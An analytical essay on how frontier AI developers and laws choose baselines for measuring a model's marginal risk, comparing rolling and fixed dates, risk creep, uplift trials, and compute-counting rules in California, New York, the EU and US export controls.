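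A company also needs to know what its rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can find this out reliably, because even assessing their own models is hard. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. A company that overestimates a rival's model, or overlooks some of the rival's safeguards, will wrongly conclude that it can relax its own.

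A rival's model is much easier to assess if it is open-weight, because anyone can download it, retrain it and measure what it does, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The owner of a closed model can also change its safeguards or withdraw it. A claim about what a new model adds is therefore sounder when it rests on a comparison with an open-weight model that the people the claim is about can afford to run.

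### The least careful developer

The companies' justification has some merit. If an equally capable open-weight model is easy to find and run, strict filters on a hosted model may mainly hinder legitimate users, while attackers use the open model instead. Anthropic adds that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and colleagues suggest that competition is a further motive, since safeguards take time and money and competitors may do without them. None of the frameworks states this motive.

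Their main objection is that this approach lets the least responsible developer set the industry's standard. Suppose that developer X blocks 50% of dangerous requests, Y blocks 95% and Z blocks 90%. If Y and Z both adopt a rule to stay more protective than the weakest rival, Y can drop to 60% and Z to 55% without breaking it. X has then lowered the whole group's standard without persuading anyone that weaker safeguards are safe. Each step down may also look too small to matter, so the total decline can grow without any single decision appearing to be the cause.

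OpenAI's other conditions restrict this. The company would also have to announce its change publicly and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. But the framework does not define "meaningfully", and OpenAI makes that judgment itself.

Williams and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where it is hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had more fatal accidents. The analogy works well for accidents, because each airline's passengers depend on that airline's precautions, but it is weaker for misuse, because an attacker who can't use one model may be able to use another.

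Under the 2026 Anthropic policy, comparison with competitors is meant to make the company more cautious. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing highly capable models, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection. It also promises to make a significant effort to adopt any clearly better safeguard that a competitor has introduced at a comparable cost.

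The second commitment applies only when *all* the relevant competitors have strong protections. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases these commitments do not cover, but it does not promise to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi therefore calls the policy a plan of action, "not a set of commitments".

The policy is stronger on disclosure. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. For the model in the first table, a year after release, that would mean publishing the absolute figure of 55% as well as the 5 points the model adds.

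## Choosing the date of the baseline

A year after its release, the model in the last example let people succeed 55% of the time, while public resources alone let them succeed 50% of the time. At release, public resources alone had given a 30% success rate. Suppose that in 2021 the rate would have been 10%. An assessor can then report that the model adds 5, 25 or 45 percentage points, depending only on the date of the baseline.

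The largest of these figures has two parts. Let *A*<sub>*t*</sub> and *P*<sub>*t*</sub> be the success rates today with and without the model, and *P*<sub>0</sub> the success rate without it at some fixed earlier date. Then

$$A_t - P_0 = (A_t - P_t) + (P_t - P_0)$$

or, in the example, 45 = 5 + 40. The model adds 5 points to what people can do today. The other 40 points are the progress that public resources have made since 2021, most of it the work of other people. A fixed baseline includes both parts, and a rolling baseline includes only the first.

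Public resources mostly accumulate, so *P*<sub>*t*</sub> is usually at least as high as *P*<sub>0</sub>, and the fixed baseline is the more cautious one. Better defenses can reverse this. Many computers that were easy to attack in 2021 have since received security updates, and if updates have outpaced the attackers' free tools, people may now succeed less often than they did then. An assessor who fixes a date should therefore state whether it applies only to the attackers' tools or also to the defenses.

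### The dates an assessor can choose

A fixed baseline year lets assessors put the results for old and new models on one chart, but they need to specify the point in the year. "2023" could mean a world before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, or a world that had GPT-4 and Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in July. Williams and colleagues give models available in 2023 as an example of a baseline from an earlier date, while *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) uses 2023-level technology as an example of a world without modern AI. Two assessors could therefore both write "2023" and disagree about whether the baseline includes a chatbot.

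A rolling baseline, dated to each release, is the right one for estimating what would change if the developer kept the model to itself.

A developer can also compare its new model with its previous one. This takes little work, since the company already has the earlier model and its test results. The UK's AI Security Institute made this kind of comparison when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the same idea to small changes. A model that the company fine-tunes or compresses from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain. But if a company's last model was poor, the new one will look like a large step even if rivals have offered the same abilities for a year.

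The last option is a world without modern AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk from attacks such as phishing, data theft and ransomware if criminals made no significant use of AI, and then estimates the risk added if all of them used it fully. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate the baseline risk from historical frequencies, incident reports, case studies and expert review. This works for crimes with a long record, but not for loss of control over an AI system, which can't happen without AI.

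An assessor has to choose the date of the baseline and, separately, whether it includes AI. A baseline without AI can include this year's scientific papers, laboratory kits and instructional videos, and exclude only chatbots. A 2021 baseline excludes newer papers and videos as well as newer chatbots, but it includes the AI of its time, such as GPT-3.

### OpenAI's use of 2021 and 2024

OpenAI uses several of these options at once. Its 2025 framework sets High and Critical thresholds for three kinds of capability, and its May 2026 governance framework sorts risks into tiers.

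| Threshold | What OpenAI compares the model with |
|---|---|
| High, biology and chemistry (2025) | Unlimited access to tools available in 2021 |
| High, cybersecurity (2025) | "Existing" bottlenecks, with no date |
| High, self-improvement (2025) | OpenAI's researchers as they worked in 2024 |
| Critical, self-improvement (2025) | The speed of AI progress in 2024 |
| Critical, biology and cybersecurity (2025) | Nothing, since the threshold describes what the model can do |
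| CBRN Tier 1 (2026) | Publicly available information or search engines, with no date |
| CBRN Tier 2 (2026) | Unlimited access to tools available in 2021 |
| Loss of control, Tiers 1 to 3 (2026) | Mostly human experts, with no date |

The 2021 date keeps the meaning of High from drifting. Without it, OpenAI's own chatbots would become part of the baseline for their successors, and each release would make it harder for the next one to count as dangerous. But OpenAI tests its models with the best scaffolding available at the time, so it is comparing today's model and today's tools with the tools of 2021, which corresponds to *A*<sub>*t*</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>. This is a sensible measure of how much more dangerous someone with the model is today than someone with the tools of 2021, but it doesn't isolate the model's contribution, because the two sides include different public resources.

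OpenAI also uses 2021 to decide which dangers the framework should track. One condition is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it without frontier AI, using only existing tools such as those of 2021. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria, but *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) reports that Meta counts other frontier models among the existing tools. If a rival's public model already lets novices cause some harm, that harm can therefore still be net new under OpenAI's criterion but not under Meta's.

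The 2024 date, by contrast, sets a baseline for speed. One way for a model to reach Critical for self-improvement is to produce a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such an improvement took about 20 weeks in 2024.

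A rolling date would be nearly useless here. Suppose that AI makes research 1.5 times faster every year. Compared with the year before, the speed-up is always 1.5, and no alarm ever goes off. Compared with 2024, it is

$$1.5,\quad 1.5^2 = 2.25,\quad 1.5^3 \approx 3.4,\quad 1.5^4 \approx 5.1$$

so the fivefold threshold is passed in the fourth year. The speed of progress in 2024 also has the advantage that people can look it up, because release dates are on record. No comparable record exists of how often novices with 2021 tools would have succeeded at making a pathogen.

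The governance framework mixes dated and undated comparisons, so it can be read in two ways. Suppose a new model helps novices with a known biological threat about as much as the best open-weight models do, which is far more help than anyone could get in 2021. If those open-weight models count as publicly available information, the new model has a "minimal advantage" and belongs in Tier 1. Compared with 2021, it belongs in Tier 2. OpenAI does not explain which comparison prevails. Tier 2 is the safer reading, and the 2021 wording would have little effect if the undated wording could override it.

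The word "existing" raises the same difficulty when applied to bottlenecks in cybersecurity. Someone else's open-weight model may since have removed a bottleneck that existed when OpenAI wrote the threshold in April 2025. If "existing" means existing today, a later model that could also remove that bottleneck would not count as removing an existing one.

These dates may change when OpenAI finishes the framework revision it announced in August 2026. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dates from December 2023. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still had separate assessments for High capability in biology and in self-improvement.

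### Whether the gpt-oss comparison conflicts with the 2021 date

OpenAI used both kinds of baseline when it decided whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss. It compared gpt-oss with o3, which stood in for the High threshold. OpenAI defines that threshold in biology by the tools of 2021, so the comparison indirectly tested gpt-oss against a 2021 baseline. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528 and the other open-weight models, which gave it a baseline from mid-2025.

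The dates suit different decisions. A company can use the 2021 comparison to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, and the 2025 comparison to decide whether withholding the weights would deny attackers anything they don't already have. OpenAI's framework covers both decisions. The company first classifies the model, and when its safety advisers later judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the risk from other companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum found that Anthropic made a similar division in mid-2025, using a fixed 2023 baseline for a model without safeguards and considering competitors' behavior when deciding which safeguards to require.

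Both comparisons supported releasing gpt-oss, since OpenAI judged that the model was below its High capability threshold and added little to what was already public. They would have conflicted if the model had been above High but still added little, like the model that scores 45 points above the 2021 baseline and 5 points above today's. The 45-point gain would call for strong safeguards, which a developer can't enforce once the weights are public, while the 5-point gain would suggest that publishing the weights changes very little.

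A model should rarely look dangerous against the rolling date but not the fixed one. Unless defenses have improved faster than tools, a model can't add more to today's resources than to those of 2021. Companies therefore mainly need a rule for models that are dangerous when measured against the fixed date but add little when measured against the rolling one, such as OpenAI's clause on rivals. A company can measure against both dates, but the results can lead to opposite decisions unless it has settled in advance which date prevails.

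### How small increases add up

The main danger of a rolling baseline is that small increases in risk can add up over several releases. Suppose novices succeed at a dangerous task 10% of the time, ten successive models each raise this by 2 points, and the industry tolerates an increase of up to 3 points per release. Each model stays within the limit when compared with its predecessor, but by the tenth release the success rate has reached 30%.

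| Release | Success rate | Increase over the previous release | Flagged by the rolling baseline? | Increase over the fixed date | Flagged by the fixed baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2 | No | 2 | No |
| 2 | 14% | 2 | No | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 16% | 2 | No | 6 | Yes |
| 5 | 20% | 2 | No | 10 | Yes |
| 10 | 30% | 2 | No | 20 | Yes |

No model is flagged with the rolling baseline, although success has become three times as common. The second release is flagged with the fixed baseline, when the total increase is only 4 points. A rolling baseline with a tolerance of τ points per release permits a total increase of up to *n*τ points after *n* releases, which would be 30 points for ten releases here.

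The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, calls this "risk creep". Chen and Alaga describe the same danger, that each model appears incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They call the two kinds of baseline "pre-AI" and "post-AI", where the post-AI kind includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' policies and found that companies were inconsistent in specifying which kind they used. If a policy doesn't specify, a reader can't tell whether "2 points" refers to the first row of the table or the last.

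A developer can also pass a rolling test by releasing smaller improvements. The test would flag one model that raised success from 10% to 30%, but not ten successive models that made the same progress between them. The total permitted increase also grows with the number of developers. If ten companies may each add 3 points a year, together they may add 30. One fix is to set a single annual limit for the whole industry, though somebody would then have to divide it among the developers.

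Expressing the tolerance as a percentage makes matters worse. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily produce exponential growth in risk. In the table the growth is a straight line, because every release adds the same 2 points. But if each release may add 20% to the existing risk, the first one also adds 2 points, and after ten releases the success rate is

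$$10\% \times 1.2^{10} \approx 62\%$$

A riskier world would then permit larger steps. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for a related reason. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

The European transport principle GAMAB also has a rolling baseline, since it compares each new system with the current state of the art. It doesn't lead to risk creep because it allows no increase in risk. A railway could replace its signals ten times under the rule, and the tenth set would still have to be at least as safe as the first. If some systems are safer than required, the standard rises over time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that shifting baselines in AI could let absolute risk increase undetected. A company that accepts "small" increases gives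 up the zero tolerance that prevents this under GAMAB.

Adopting the zero tolerance as well would stop nearly every new frontier model that is better at biology or programming than the public ones, unless safeguards kept the extra ability from attackers. The Frontier Model Forum mentions a milder version, in which developers commit to safety standards at least as strict as those now common in the industry and share enough information for others to do the same. This would limit how far safeguards could weaken, though the models they protect could still become more capable.

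### When a fixed date stops being useful

In the table, the fixed baseline flags nine of the ten models. After the second release, the flag adds no information, although the size of the increase still does.

The problem is worse once public resources alone are enough to cross the line. In the first example, people with 2021 tools succeeded 10% of the time, so a tolerance of 3 points puts the line at 13%. People using only public resources now succeed 50% of the time. Every later model therefore crosses the line, even one that adds nothing, because its users can also use those resources. Even a spelling checker would count as dangerous by this test, because its users succeed 50% of the time, 40 points more than in 2021, although the checker contributes nothing to that increase.

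One remedy is to limit both sides of the comparison to the public resources of 2021. The spelling checker then adds nothing, as it should. But no attacker uses the model with only 2021 tools, and the test could miss the danger of combining it with newer datasets and tools.

It is usually better to keep the old threshold and add higher ones. If 50% of people can now succeed at a task, that is alarming even if no single company caused it, and a government would want to know. Assessors can use a higher threshold to tell the new models apart, as OpenAI has begun to do in cybersecurity. The GPT-6.2 system card lists tests for both High and Critical capability in biology, but only for Critical capability in cybersecurity.

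The Frontier Model Forum also objects that fixed standards could handicap a careful developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that no company may be able to sustain them without industry-wide standards. These objections are serious when applied to a fixed rule about safeguards, but much weaker when applied to a fixed measurement. A company can report that its model adds 45 points to what was possible in 2021 and still argue that a particular safeguard would achieve little given what its rivals have published.

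Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, scientists publish new methods, and criminals learn from one another. If the baseline date is fixed, an assessor will attribute the effects of these changes to the model being assessed. The assessor can separate these effects from the model's by also comparing what people can do with the model to what they could do today without AI, using the same cheaper equipment and new methods.

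### What the control group may use

In an uplift trial, assessors randomly assign volunteers to a group that may use the model or a control group that may not. The control group is the baseline, so the baseline date depends on when the assessors run the trial and what their rules allow that group to use.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 novices who worked in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the control group had internet access but no AI models. Access to the models did not significantly change how many people completed the core set of tasks.

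The baseline in this trial was the internet of 2025 without AI. OpenAI's baseline, the tools available in 2021, also excludes modern chatbots, but it lacks the papers and laboratory videos from 2022 to 2025 that this control group could use. If those sources helped, a control group limited to the tools of 2021 would have done worse, and the models would have appeared more useful. The trial also didn't measure how much the models helped beyond the open-weight models of the time, because nobody in the control group could use one.

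*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* says that uplift studies of weapons and cyberattacks usually use internet search as the baseline, but that for a particular release, a comparison with other available language models could be more valuable. It also says that developers must not make an open-weight release depend on how it compares with their previous one, calling this a slippery slope.

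Organizers could get closer to 2021 by restricting the control group to archived web pages and old software, but they can't undo the effects of participants' past AI use. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years may have learned biology from it, and will bring that knowledge into a control group that is supposed to have no AI. This raises *P* and makes the model look less useful. Programmers who have come to depend on AI may instead work more slowly without it than they did in 2021, which lowers *P* and makes the model look more useful.

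Volunteers with no experience of AI are becoming hard to find, and those who remain may differ from everyone else in age, education or interest in technology. The organizers also have to block the AI-written answers that search engines now put above their results, and they can't remove every web page written with a chatbot's help.

A partial solution is to run a good control group once and keep its results. Later trials can use the same tasks, laboratory and time limits, and compare volunteers using new models with the stored results. This comparison is weaker than a randomized one, since the later volunteers may be more skilled or better instructed. The stored results still become more valuable each year, because organizers who need a 2026 baseline in 2030 can no longer collect one.

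A trial can also measure two baselines at once if it has three groups. One uses the internet without AI, another adds the best open-weight models, and the last adds the new model as well. The price is precision. With success rates near 50% and 153 volunteers, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{76.5}} \approx 16 \text{ points}$$

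if there are two groups, and about 19 points if there are three groups of 51. Adding a group costs relatively little accuracy. But in neither design could the trial detect an increase of 2 or 3 points, so a series of such trials could miss every step in the ten-release example. It would probably detect the full 20 points, and only if someone compared the tenth model with the original baseline.

### The objection that marginal reasoning discourages coordination

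Some critics reject comparison with the present altogether. They argue that a laboratory running a 1% risk each month of starting a pandemic is not excused because another laboratory is equally careless. If every company considers only the small risk it adds, none has a reason to propose a limit for all, and this reasoning makes a dangerous situation seem normal.

The arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose three companies each have an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 87.5%. If one company stops, the chance falls to 75%, so each company can truthfully say that it adds only 12.5 points. The three additions total 37.5 points, less than half of the 87.5 points that all three would remove by stopping together. This gap nearly disappears when the individual risks are small. At 1% each, the combined risk is about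 2.97% and the three additions total about 2.94 points.

One reply is that most people who build frontier AI don't defend it by pointing to their small marginal risk. They believe their participation makes a good outcome more likely, perhaps because they would be more careful than whoever took their place, and abandoning the concept of marginal risk wouldn't change that belief. This may well be true of people's motives, but it doesn't answer the objection to company policies, some of which do refer to rivals' models.

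A better reply is that 12.5 points is the correct figure for a company that has to decide alone, because if the other two will continue whatever it does, stopping removes only 12.5 points. The figure is wrong when the companies together, or a government, could stop all three. Biosecurity involves both individual and collective decisions. Williams and colleagues note that people in the field occasionally treat one more laboratory working on a familiar virus as a relatively small added risk, but those laboratories are all strictly regulated. AI companies mostly make the same marginal argument without a regulator who monitors the total risk.

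The choice of date affects how easily companies can coordinate. If the date is fixed, they can all agree to the same limit and check whether anyone has exceeded it. A rolling date changes the limit whenever a competitor releases something, which gives a company that wants more freedom a reason to welcome reckless releases by its rivals.

A baseline dated in the future would be worse still. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers whether companies should take into account the systems they expect their competitors to build. If they did, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to, and the forecast would help cause the risk it was meant to describe.

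### Reporting both baselines

A developer can avoid most of these problems by publishing both figures. In the first example, it could report that the success rate of people with the model and today's public resources is 45 points higher than that of people with the tools of 2021, and 5 points higher than that of people with today's public resources alone. Readers can then work out that improvements in public resources since 2021 account for the other 40 points.

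The extra work is modest if the developer has already measured *A* and *P*, because only *P*<sub>0</sub> is new. *P*<sub>0</sub> is also the least certain of the three, since it usually comes from historical records or expert estimates instead of an experiment. If experts put the 2021 success rate between 5% and 20%, the developer should report an increase of 35 to 50 points, not just the midpoint. The whole range is far above a tolerance of 3 points, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact value of *P*<sub>0</sub>.

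A more serious concern is that the developer will put the smaller figure in the headline. This is nearly always the rolling figure, and a company under pressure to release will consider it more relevant. Publishing both figures doesn't prevent this, but it lets critics notice. It works better if the company states before testing how it will use each figure. For example, it could use the fixed baseline to determine whether a model needs strong safeguards, and the rolling one only to determine whether withholding the model would reduce the risk. In some places the law already specifies part of the comparison, and the developer then has to report that version as well.

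Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use, publish more about the factors behind their estimates, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last recommendation requires a limit on total risk, which neither kind of baseline provides. A fixed-date baseline shows how much risk has risen since that date, but if risk was already too high in 2021, it would still be too high even if it had not risen since.

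Older industries set such limits directly. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Neither limit depends on how dangerous other aircraft or power stations are.

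OpenAI's Critical thresholds for biology and cybersecurity also have no baseline, although they limit capability rather than the probability of harm. One covers a model that can complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human help when connected to tools and equipment. An assessor applying it doesn't have to reconstruct what was available in 2021, but does have to decide which tools to connect, and the date of those tools can change the result.

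## What laws count as already available

A developer can choose the baseline for its own safety claim, but some AI laws contain fixed baselines. Lawmakers have had to decide whether to attribute harm to a model when people could have caused it with other public resources, and whether a company that builds on someone else's model is responsible for the computing already used to train it. The second question matters because several laws use the number of operations in a model's training as a rough measure of how dangerous it could be.

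An invented firm, Fennick, shows where the answers differ. It downloads an open-weight language model whose developer used 9.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it, and fine-tunes it with a tenth as many. The total is

$$9.5 \times 10^{25} + 0.95 \times 10^{25} = 1.045 \times 10^{26}$$

Fennick keeps the new weights to itself, sells access to the model in California, New York and the European Union, and earns $40 million a year.

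### Public information in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) regulates developers of the largest models. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

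California's definition excludes the risk from information that a model outputs if the public can get it in a substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models are trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, and they include the large open-weight language models. The baseline therefore counts public documents as already available, but not answers from other foundation models. For Fennick, the result depends on where else people could find the information its model outputs.

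| Where else people can get the information | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|
| A textbook or an ordinary website | Yes |
| Only another company's open-weight model | No |
| A website that posts another model's answers | Unclear |
| Thirty papers that each contain one piece of it | Probably not, since no source has it in a similar form |

The exclusion of foundation models matters a great deal, because without it a developer could have argued that an open-weight model is "a publicly available source". A California State Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 uses only that phrase in its summary, though it lists the exclusion among the bill's amendments.

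Suppose people succeed at a dangerous task 45% of the time with Fennick's model, 40% of the time with existing open-weight models, and 12% of the time with public documents alone. Fennick could accurately report that its model adds 5 percentage points to what people can already do. But it couldn't use the 40% figure to qualify its model for California's exclusion, because that figure depends on other foundation models.

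The exclusion works like a baseline without general-purpose AI. Because it has no cutoff date, it covers more of what a model might reveal as scientists publish more. It covers only information, so it doesn't extend to things a document cannot do, such as troubleshooting a failed experiment or running a cyberattack by itself, even if every fact the model uses is public.

SB 53 separately excludes harm from a model used together with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This exclusion covers the spelling checker, which contributed nothing. If the model did contribute materially, however, the developer cannot subtract what the other software contributed. The statute does not set a threshold for a material contribution, so it is unclear whether 5 points would be enough.

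### Who answers for the starting model's compute

A "frontier model" under SB 53 is a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier foundation model, so the starting model's compute counts toward the total. The model Fennick downloaded is below the threshold, but Fennick's version is above it, even though neither company used 10<sup>26</sup> operations itself.

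Whether Fennick is a "frontier developer" is harder to determine. The definition covers someone who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specifications for one. Those specifications include the rule about counting the original run, which suggests that Fennick is covered. But Fennick itself used only 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. If only its own computing counts, Fennick is not a frontier developer under California law, even though its model is a frontier model.

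An argument for the broader reading is that without it, the counting rule would matter mainly to companies that modify their own models. The narrower reading fits the words "has used" better, as well as the legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A careful firm in Fennick's position would assume that the law applies.

A small frontier developer has fairly light duties. Fennick would have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also could not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a badly worded inability claim could count as one. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

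### New York's version

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats, almost word for word, California's exclusion for public information, its rule for counting compute and its definition of a frontier developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states also use the same definition of catastrophic risk. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

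The original act also covered models made by knowledge distillation, as the National Law Review explains, and this difference between the states would have mattered for public resources. The amended definitions have no such clause, so neither state now explicitly counts a teacher model's compute.

New York also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for a harm. After an attack, a company might use that provision to blame a rival's open-weight model. That model would still not count as a public source of information under the definition of catastrophic risk.

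### The European Union's one-third test

Under the EU's AI Act, most duties fall on a model's "provider", normally the company that develops it and places it on the market. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Fennick's starting model is well above that threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

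The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose that a modifier becomes the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign of this is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Fennick used a tenth, so it would not ordinarily become the provider.

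The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. People who modify large models would reach a single absolute threshold sooner than people who make the same change to small ones. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the relative threshold. Its *General FAQ* similarly says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

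Fennick's position changes if it does not know how much compute went into the starting model and cannot estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the guidelines then replace the usual threshold with a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations:

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \;<\; 9.5 \times 10^{24}$$

Fennick is above this threshold and becomes the provider. Its legal position depends on whether the original developer disclosed a number, even though its work and the model are the same either way. In practice, Fennick may be able to estimate that number from the model's size and the amount of training data, if the developer has published both.

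The one-third test is simple to apply but a poor measure of what fine-tuning can change. The s1 project more than doubled a model's score on competition problems with about 1/350,000 of the compute used to train the starting model. The Commission calls its test indicative, so a regulator could still find that a small modification had made a significant difference. Although the guidelines do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

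### How the EU counts synthetic data

Under the guidelines, the compute that produced the starting weights counts towards a modified model's cumulative total when that model is classified. Fennick's version therefore has a total of 1.045 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in Europe too. Unlike in California, this total does not by itself make Fennick responsible for the model.

A developer must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, meaning data produced by an AI model, even for examples it discarded. It can leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that is public, because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. California's exclusion, by contrast, requires someone to decide whether a public text came from a foundation model.

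This rule can also change the answer for Fennick. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Suppose that Fennick uses its starting model to generate ten tokens for every one it keeps, and then trains once on those it kept. Counting the generation multiplies its compute by

$$\frac{10 \times 2 + 6}{6} \approx 4.3$$

Its share rises from 10% to about 43% of the original compute, which is over a third. If the same examples had come from a public dataset, the share would have stayed at 10%.

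The distinction exists because a company can't easily find out how much compute went into a file it downloaded. But the distinction also gives developers some incentive to publish their synthetic data, which would make it free for everyone, including attackers.

The guidelines are more lenient about distillation. A developer does not have to count the compute used to train the teacher model, whether or not the teacher's weights are public. It also does not have to count failed experiments that contributed to the model only through what its staff learned from them.

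### Comparisons in the EU's Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show they are meeting their duties. Its safety and security chapter compares new models with existing ones for two purposes.

A provider may do less testing for a particular risk, and does not need independent outside evaluators, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the provider must have no reason to expect new routes to harm or weaker safeguards. The provider must also know the reference model well and have good grounds to consider its risk acceptable.

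An open-weight model doesn't qualify as a reference just because it is already public. This rules out the argument that a dangerous model is acceptable because an equally dangerous one is available. The near-zero tolerance for higher scores resembles GAMAB, the European transport principle, and limits how much risk can gradually increase.

Availability does matter for the Code's security commitment. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is the same as for Google DeepMind's clause on theft. The exemption covers only protection against theft and unauthorized access, so the provider still has its other duties, such as assessing misuse.

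If Fennick became a provider and signed the Code, neither comparison would help it much. If its fine-tuning improved the model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities, the new version would no longer be similarly safe to the original. Fennick would also have to protect the weights, unless someone had published a better model.

### American export controls and the best open model

In January 2025, the United States tied a legal threshold directly to open-weight models. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to export the closed weights of models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and issued the rule, planned to refuse most applications, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries or territories.

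Published weights needed no license. The Bureau judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of no open-weight model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It also exempted closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the most advanced published model. In effect, the threshold was

$$T = \max\left(10^{26},\; N_{\text{open}}\right)$$

where *N*<sub>open</sub> is the number of operations needed to match the best open model's benchmark scores with the most efficient published methods. If matching that model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a company could export a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The law firm analysis ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that this let the scale "float upwards". It could not float back down, because the rule did not lower *N*<sub>open</sub> when training methods improved.

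The Bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model if a stronger one was free. But the exemption compared models by compute rather than capability. A company with better unpublished methods could use less compute than *N*<sub>open</sub> and still build a more capable model than any open one. The Bureau recognized elsewhere in the document that closed developers had such methods, so its test could have exempted models that people had good reason to steal.

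A further exemption covered models derived from published weights. A developer could modify an open model using up to 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> additional operations, or 25% of *N*<sub>open</sub> if that was higher, before the new weights became controlled. The explanatory text gives the first figure as 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Fennick's 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> additional operations were below both figures, so it could have exported its closed version without a license, even though the total operations exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>.

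The Bureau also counted the compute used to generate private synthetic data if more than 10% of a model's training operations used such data from a single other model. If the other model's weights were closed, the Bureau counted the compute used to train it as well, which the EU never requires. Fennick's fine-tuning makes up one eleventh of all the operations, or about 9.1%. On the most natural reading, that is just below the cutoff, so Fennick still needs no license.

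### Foreign availability and the rule's withdrawal

The idea of exempting what others can already get comes from an older test in American export law called foreign availability. An item meets the test when a country can get a comparable one from a non-American source in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. For instance, a ban on selling a machine tool achieves little if a foreign factory will supply an equally good one.

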